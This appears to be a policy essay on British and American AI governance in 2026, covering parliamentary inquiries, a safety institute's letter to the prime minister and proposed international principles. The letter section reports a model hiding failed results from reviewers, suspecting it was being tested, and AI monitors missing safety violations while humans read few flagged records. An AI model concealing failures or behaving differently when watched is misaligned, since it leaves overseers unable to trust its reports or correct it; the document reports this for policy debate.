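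Binding American rules have come from states. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override some state AI laws.

### Two committees ask for a British law

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill. It wants a law that sorts AI systems by risk, bans some uses, and requires developers as well as users to look for dangers in advance. A single independent regulator would have the power to punish offenders. The government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

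Some high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could use them. This is the part of the proposal closest to a power to hold back a model. But the committee was concerned with risks to human rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A recruitment tool poses those risks more obviously than a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. Whether such a model needed approval would therefore depend largely on how Parliament defined "high risk".

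Ministers made no commitment. On 23 September Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October ministers were struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover. In a House of Lords debate in June, a speaker had said that the government was willing to legislate on cybersecurity but hesitated over AI safety because it feared slowing growth and believed that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

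Byrne's committee opened its own inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then asked representatives of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with the UK institute, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes. Five weeks later its MPs published a list of ten gaps in British AI policy. They found that the government lacked:

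- a definition of how much harm is acceptable
- a legal right to examine models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- enough control over how companies train models and use them internally
- evidence of safety before a release
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a power to restrict or halt deployment
- strong enough safeguards for releases that nobody can undo, such as open-weight models
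- adequate ways to get compensation for harm
- sufficient protection for whistleblowers

The MPs praised the UK institute's work as "invaluable" but complained that nobody had to act on it. They also acknowledged that most developers of advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British law might keep a company from selling a dangerous model in Britain, but it couldn't prevent the company from building that model in California, and it could do little about an open-weight model released abroad. The committee therefore recommended an international convention alongside British legislation.

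### The institute's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter, which he published the next day. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models while people's ability to supervise those models was weakening. They thought AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it if this course continued, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain".

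*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to ai-monitor, an OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the beginning of the year. These are the companies' own figures, and a roughly twelvefold increase in the work researchers direct need not mean an equal increase in progress.

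The letter's evidence on supervision is more worrying. Around 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read only about 50 of them.

The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave poor results for the obvious remedy of having AI check AI. The model missed 19 per cent of the known safety violations when it reviewed records of another model's behaviour, and 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning, possibly because the reasoning made the violations sound justified. GPT-6.2 Astra also hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85 per cent of runs it suspected it was being tested.

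The directors told Burnham there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. OpenAI nevertheless sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. That may be reasonable, since the results don't prove the model is too dangerous to use, but no British official had the legal power to stop the sale.

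### Burnham's speech and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. He said that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control. Kyle's documents of February 2025 had mentioned loss of control only briefly, but it was now at the top of the prime minister's agenda.

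The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four principles that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

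Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The UK institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The government's latest Budget had added £500 million for purposes including testing frontier models and protecting schools and hospitals from cyber-attacks.

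The third principle could give testers much better access. Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This would help with a problem the directors had raised, that companies use their strongest models internally for months before government testers see them. But none of the four principles covers who could stop a release or what would happen to a company that refused to let the experts in.

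Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. The one law he promised to pass on 30 November, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tightens the rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and covers data centres. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It mostly regulates organisations that attackers might target, not the companies whose models could help the attackers.

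Britain could negotiate a G20 agreement and legislate at the same time, as Byrne's committee proposed. There is a good argument for negotiating first. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and an agreement that included them would cover almost every company that can build a frontier model, which a British law could not. If Britain legislated alone, it might also lose some of the early access that the companies now give voluntarily. But an agreement needs the consent of a US administration that told its own testing centre to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. Britain's G20 presidency also lasts only a year, and the institute's directors think the danger is growing now.

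Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails. But a company that wants guardrails in general can still object to one that would delay its next product.

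### Do rules need testers first?

The best defence of the surviving work is that governments can't write good rules without it. DSIT made this argument when it founded the UK institute in 2023, saying governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better.

A law could forbid companies from releasing any model that would substantially help a beginner make a biological weapon. To enforce it, officials would have to decide how much help is "substantial", run experiments with beginners, and test the model without its safeguards. If the developer went to court, officials would have to defend their methods against the developer's experts. The UK institute can already do much of this. A government that closed its institute and later wanted such a law would first have to hire the staff and develop the tests, perhaps during an emergency.

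Recent events in Britain support the argument. Burnham told MPs that his speech was based partly on the institute's advice, and the MPs who demanded new powers relied on having an institute that could use them. In May, a week before Trump signed his order on classified testing, The Star reported that his administration was also considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to the British approach.

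Testing would give firmer support, though, to a law that lets officials block a model after a bad result than to one that has them certify models as safe. A regulator has good reason to stop a release if the model breaks out of a sandbox or gives usable instructions for a weapon, but learns much less from good behavior if the model has picked up signs that it is being tested.

### Does voluntary testing take the place of rules?

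The opposite argument is that voluntary testing makes binding rules less likely. A company can tell customers that a government has examined its model, and many will assume that the model passed, even though the UK institute does not pass or fail models. Ministers can point to the tests when someone asks what they are doing about AI. Testers who need a company's permission to examine its next model also have a reason not to embarrass it over the current one.

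In February 2025, Kyle promised a law on compulsory testing, but Britain still has none. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether they thought voluntary commitments were still enough. In the United States, Trump's order expanded classified testing but ruled out mandatory licences.

But both governments had other reasons to avoid regulation. British ministers feared slower growth, and American officials feared losing to China. Testing took the place of rules only if one of these governments would have been willing to pass rules without it. That is hard to believe of the Trump administration and a little easier to believe of Britain. But in autumn 2026 the British institute strengthened the case for legislation. Both parliamentary committees cited the institute's lack of legal power as a gap in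 the law, and its directors supplied the evidence for Burnham's warning.

The UK institute has reported problems with AI companies' models even though it depends on those companies. It named an Anthropic model as the main offender in its report on the July incident, and its directors told the prime minister about GPT-6.2 Astra's failures although OpenAI had helped to pay for the institute's grants. In the United States, officials, not AI companies, told the testers to stop publishing.

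The complaint about false approval applies much better to Trump's pact than to either government's tests. Zuckerberg said the companies had created the pact to assure Americans that their technology was trustworthy. A president's signature backs that assurance, but the companies choose their auditors and decide what the public learns. Britain's proposed standards could have a similar flaw if they explain how to test a model but let its developer decide what to do about a bad result.
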